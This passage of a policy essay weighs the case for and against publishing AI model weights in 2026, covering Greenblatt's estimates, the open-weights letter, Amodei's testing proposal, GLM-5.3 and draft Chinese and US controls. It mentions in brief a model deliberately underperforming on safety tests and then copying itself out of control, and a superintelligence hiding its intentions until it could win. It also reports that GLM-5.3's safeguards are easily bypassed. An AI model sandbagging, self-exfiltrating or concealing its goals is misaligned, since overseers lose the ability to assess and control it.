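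He still thought such releases would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would better understand what AI can do. Since he put the chance of AI takeover at about 30 per cent, even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. He would not campaign for the releases, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he thought people worried about takeover should not campaign against them either.

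Greenblatt was not very persuaded by the argument that opposing early releases would set a useful precedent. He argued that campaigners would have to start a big fight against a popular cause, over a demand they might only half believe in, for a win he called "somewhat questionable (and not that impactful)". The win might also be unnecessary, because he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to keep publishing weights by the time open releases became harmful. He expected releases to become harmful once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. His argument is even stronger for safe models, because opposing their release prevents no direct harm.

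He preferred to hold companies to their existing promises. If a company has said it will withhold models above a certain level of danger, critics can insist that it do so without opposing the release of any model below that level.

Much depends on Greenblatt's guess that developers will stop publishing their models. He concedes in a note that a company might have commercial reasons to continue however capable its models become. A developer could also publish a dangerous model by mistake. One commenter on the essay worried that a model might deliberately do badly in safety tests, then copy itself beyond anyone's control after release. A general habit of withholding capable models might help in that case, but a willingness to withhold only dangerous ones would not, because the developer would believe the model was safe.

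Another commenter thought some people should object early so that they would have credibility after something went wrong. GPT-2 is a reason to doubt this, since early warnings about it made later warnings easier to dismiss. A more practical objection was that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold their largest models and preserve most of the research benefit. In reply, someone pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and predicted that they would move to larger ones.

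SB 1047 supports Greenblatt's point about how demanding a fight would be, because the bill provoked a large one even though its threshold was above every open model then available. It gives less support for waiting, since people who will fight for models that don't yet exist are unlikely to give up more easily once they are using them.

### What restraint might save

Greenblatt's estimate makes it possible to put a rough value on a precedent. Suppose that withholding one safe model now would cut the chance that anyone later publishes a model that helps amateurs make bioweapons by one percentage point, say from 60 to 59 per cent. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured such an effect. The saving would be:

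0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so this would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which is a large amount to weigh against the benefits of a single free model.

Early restraint prevents far fewer deaths if other developers would publish anyway. If the precedent affects only the company that sets it, making that company one percentage point less likely to publish a dangerous model, and a rival would publish an equivalent in nine cases out of ten, the number of deaths prevented falls to 100 a year. If a rival always would, it falls to almost none. The case for early restraint therefore depends on the precedent influencing other developers or governments.

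Greenblatt thinks these releases reduce a greater danger, so anyone who accepts his whole argument would not want to prevent them. The calculation is for people who accept his estimate of the harm but doubt the benefit.

### Whom a delay affects

Rivals may also publish later instead of never, in which case withholding gains time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of whom withholding delays. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may be able to steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders with few resources often can't, and opportunistic attackers usually have even fewer alternatives.

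In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of finding an adequate substitute for the withheld model. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt). That is also the share of the model's usefulness that immediate release would add for the group at that date, because the rest would have reached it anyway. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. These are assumptions, not measurements, and they give the following results:

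| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share added by release, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

At these rates, withholding hinders defenders more than it hinders sophisticated attackers. Commey warns that this does not make release the better policy, because opportunistic attackers gain the most from release and nobody can undo it. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each came out best under some assumptions. One policy gives selected defenders the model first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. This head start helps only if the defenders have their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

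The amateurs in Greenblatt's estimate belong in the bottom row, so withholding should work best against the people he worries about. But Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, whereas a rival's open release would reach all of them on the same day. Withholding therefore delays amateurs only until another developer publishes a comparable model. By 2025, several of the developers most likely to do so were Chinese companies that American law could not easily stop.

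## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models, and what developers did

Several of the firms best known for open weights stopped releasing them, at least for a while. OpenAI kept its large language models closed for almost six years after GPT-2, and by 2026 Meta and Alibaba had both withheld some of their strongest models. Stopping should have been hard for these firms if publishing safe models obliges a company to keep publishing.

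### Companies that closed and reopened

Meta published its Llama models from 2023 onwards but kept a later family, Muse Spark, closed. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether the weights would follow (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Six weeks later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta said the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing both security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

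Alibaba's reasons look more commercial. It published most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its own service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about revenue. Alibaba then withheld the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 too. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation, because Alibaba runs a large cloud service and wants customers on it. With Qwen 3.8, the company went back to publishing its top models, while seeking a share of the revenue of other firms that host them.

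So years of open releases did not force either company to publish its best model. Muse Wonder is the more useful case because Meta gave security as one of its reasons, but Meta also cited performance, so it is hard to know whether security alone would have been enough for it to withhold the model. Both companies returned to open weights within months. That could mean staying closed hurt them, though Alibaba's new terms suggest it had found a way to make money from models it gives away.

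Z.AI moved in the opposite direction, from closed to open. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but Li Zixuan, one of its directors, has said that the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model in January 2025 changed the leadership's mind. Cheung and Wang report Li's explanation that publishing weights made a company famous and brought in paying customers, and that Americans would not have trusted a Chinese firm's closed service anyway. DeepSeek's release did influence Z.AI, but by showing that openness was good for business. ByteDance saw the same success and kept its Doubao models closed.

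### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The first American restriction of the summer applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that they stayed off for nearly three weeks, and attributes the order to a disagreement between Anthropic and the White House over how serious a security vulnerability was.

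No government could do that to a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The order also gave customers a reason to want such models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted the policy specialist Saif Khan, who expected that, "at least on the margin", much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones.

On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for website coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against foreign developers who "distil" stronger American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs. Cheung and Wang add that people in Washington were discussing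 labels showing where a model came from and a ban on open-weight models from particular countries.

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), organised by the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the 25 original signatories had an obvious stake in open-weight models. Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs publish them, though Meta's newest models were still closed when it signed. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that models run on, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Perplexity and Replit sell applications built largely on other companies' models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that do the same.

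The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that policymakers should avoid "premature restrictions". The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions. But the signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a developer cannot recall the weights of a released model after it has demonstrably done harm.

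Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, and a later Lawfare article counted more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Moonshot uploaded K3's full weights on 27 July, a day early. In mid-August Cheung and Wang wrote that the US government still had no legal tool for controlling published weights. The letter may have helped prevent it from gaining one, but officials had been threatening to restrict files that a foreign company was about to put on the internet, and that would have been difficult even without the letter.

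### Amodei's alternative

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement published on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

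Amodei asked for three other measures. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China and act against large-scale distillation, and he wanted governments to require that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought the testing would have to be global, with China taking part. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences against it would take years.

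Amodei's position competes with both the precedent objection and the letter. He would let developers publish safe models freely and rely on governments to catch the dangerous one. This assumes that a government could still block a release from a popular developer if the model did badly.

Critics thought Amodei was proposing a ban under another name. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The full headline of Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities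 within a year, so supporting only harmless models might then exclude all the best open ones.

The critics have a point that a test that treats open and closed models alike could stop nearly every open model above a certain ability. Suppose two models can write equally dangerous malware. The closed model's developer can pass by showing that it blocks harmful requests and bans the users who make them, but the open model's publisher can't, because an attacker would strip out the safeguards and run the model privately.

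Unlike a ban, however, it would leave the weaker models alone. Amodei also pointed to research on training methods that might make open models safer, and wanted testing to determine whether they work. A commentary in Tech Policy Press similarly called a ban on open models a terrible idea, but said this did not mean open models should be exempt from rules that require developers to reduce risk.

### Why so many companies signed

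The precedent objection predicts a coalition like this one, and past releases partly explain what held it together. A ban on Chinese models in 2026 would have hit businesses already using them, whereas the Californian start-ups that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 were defending models that nobody had yet built. But the signatories began with an older precedent, the open-source software movement of the 1980s, which they could have cited even if Meta had never published Llama.

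Commercial interest is a simpler explanation for most of the first 25 names. Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models, whether or not earlier models were safe. But the two explanations overlap, because a company such as Hugging Face has a business to defend only because so many developers have published models.

Google and OpenAI are harder to explain this way, since both make their money mainly from closed models. Only days before, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thought they discouraged investment in the most advanced AI, according to an article from the think tank ICLE. Masnick writes that attention quickly turned to the leading laboratories missing from the letter, which led OpenAI and Google to reconsider. They seem to have responded to the pressure of expectation, which OpenAI had already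 felt in 2019. Anthropic felt it too and still refused to sign, so a company could resist the pressure if it accepted the consequences.

Fear of China made officials want restrictions, but rivalry with China was also an argument against them. A Brookings commentary called policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI, and Masnick argued that restrictions would leave the world building on foreign tools.

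The dispute centred on Chinese models. If American developers had withheld every safe model since 2023, American businesses might have come to depend even more on Qwen and Kimi. Withholding models early would have weakened this coalition only if Chinese developers had done it too, and a company like Z.AI had little reason to, because it needed openness to win any foreign customers.

### Waiting for the first disaster

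Alexander thinks it would be a mistake to fight this coalition in advance. Greenblatt had reached a similar conclusion mainly by weighing the benefits of open models, but Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten is about politics. He says the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster, then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one begins. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID. He concludes that people worried about AI should use their influence only on dangers where the first warning would come too late. He counts a takeover by a superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win.

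He doesn't think criminal use of open models is. If criminals use them for hacking, the damage may run to billions of dollars, and he expects governments to ban open weights long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism worries him more, but most past attempts killed nobody, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an early attack that killed two people would provoke a ban. He also thinks that opposing the supporters of open weights now would use up goodwill and fail anyway, because they are "strong and totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause".

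Alexander thus accepts half of the precedent objection. He agrees that the coalition can block restrictions today, but expects it to lose that power after the first serious harm.

Alexander himself raises the main difficulty, which is that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning, because bioterrorists are rare and AI is improving fast. If open models went from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold within a year, and only one group tried anything that year, the first attack might well come near the end of it. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. Hacking might well lead to a ban on further releases, but copies of the model that did the damage would still be on thousands of hard drives.

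He is also reassured by the lead of closed models, which he puts at about six months, because it gives everyone that long to prepare if something dangerous appears in a closed model first. The lead has been shrinking, at least in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent Chinese models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of a closed model from December 2025 and the hacking ability of one from February 2026.

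Averages like these can hide large differences. The two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking real software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and it was much better at hacking than its predecessor. In August the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of that skill, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI at first held back the weights, citing safety,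 and that a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving that reason for a delay.

The delay lasted only weeks, and the model was out by the end of September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and the attacks were simulated. But CAISI, which is not a competitor, had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders could benefit from it too.

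Z.AI had described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone running the weights on their own computer can leave out the first two.

This release comes closest so far to what the precedent objection predicts, because Z.AI recognised a danger, held its model back, and then published it anyway. But there is no evidence that earlier releases made it do so. Z.AI may have believed that its safeguards and the head start for defenders were enough, and it had commercial reasons to publish regardless of what its users expected.

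### Beijing drafts controls

China's government could have stopped the release. Webster infers from its inaction on earlier models, including Kimi K3, that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He expects them to step in only when security risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits of openness.

In July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options included barring public release. Chinese scholars were proposing "tiered governance". In one version, which Cheung and Wang describe, developers would only have to register basic open models. More advanced models would face export controls and a security assessment, and those that bear on national security would in principle stay closed.

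On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft excludes anything already public. Consultation ran until 15 November. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, interpreted it as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models but had not yet done so.

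By then start-ups and research institutes around the world relied on Chinese models, but Beijing still drafted controls. Foreign users have little influence over the Chinese government, so their dependence may even make the threat of withdrawal more useful to Beijing. The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that past releases can't be undone, but it doesn't commit Beijing to allowing more. If China began to block dangerous releases, American restraint would achieve more, because attackers could no longer count on a Chinese equivalent appearing a few months later.

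### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government this power without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

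None of these is law. Requiring approval before release could keep a dangerous model's weights private if the final law covered open-weight models, but it would not stop Moonshot or Z.AI from publishing in China.
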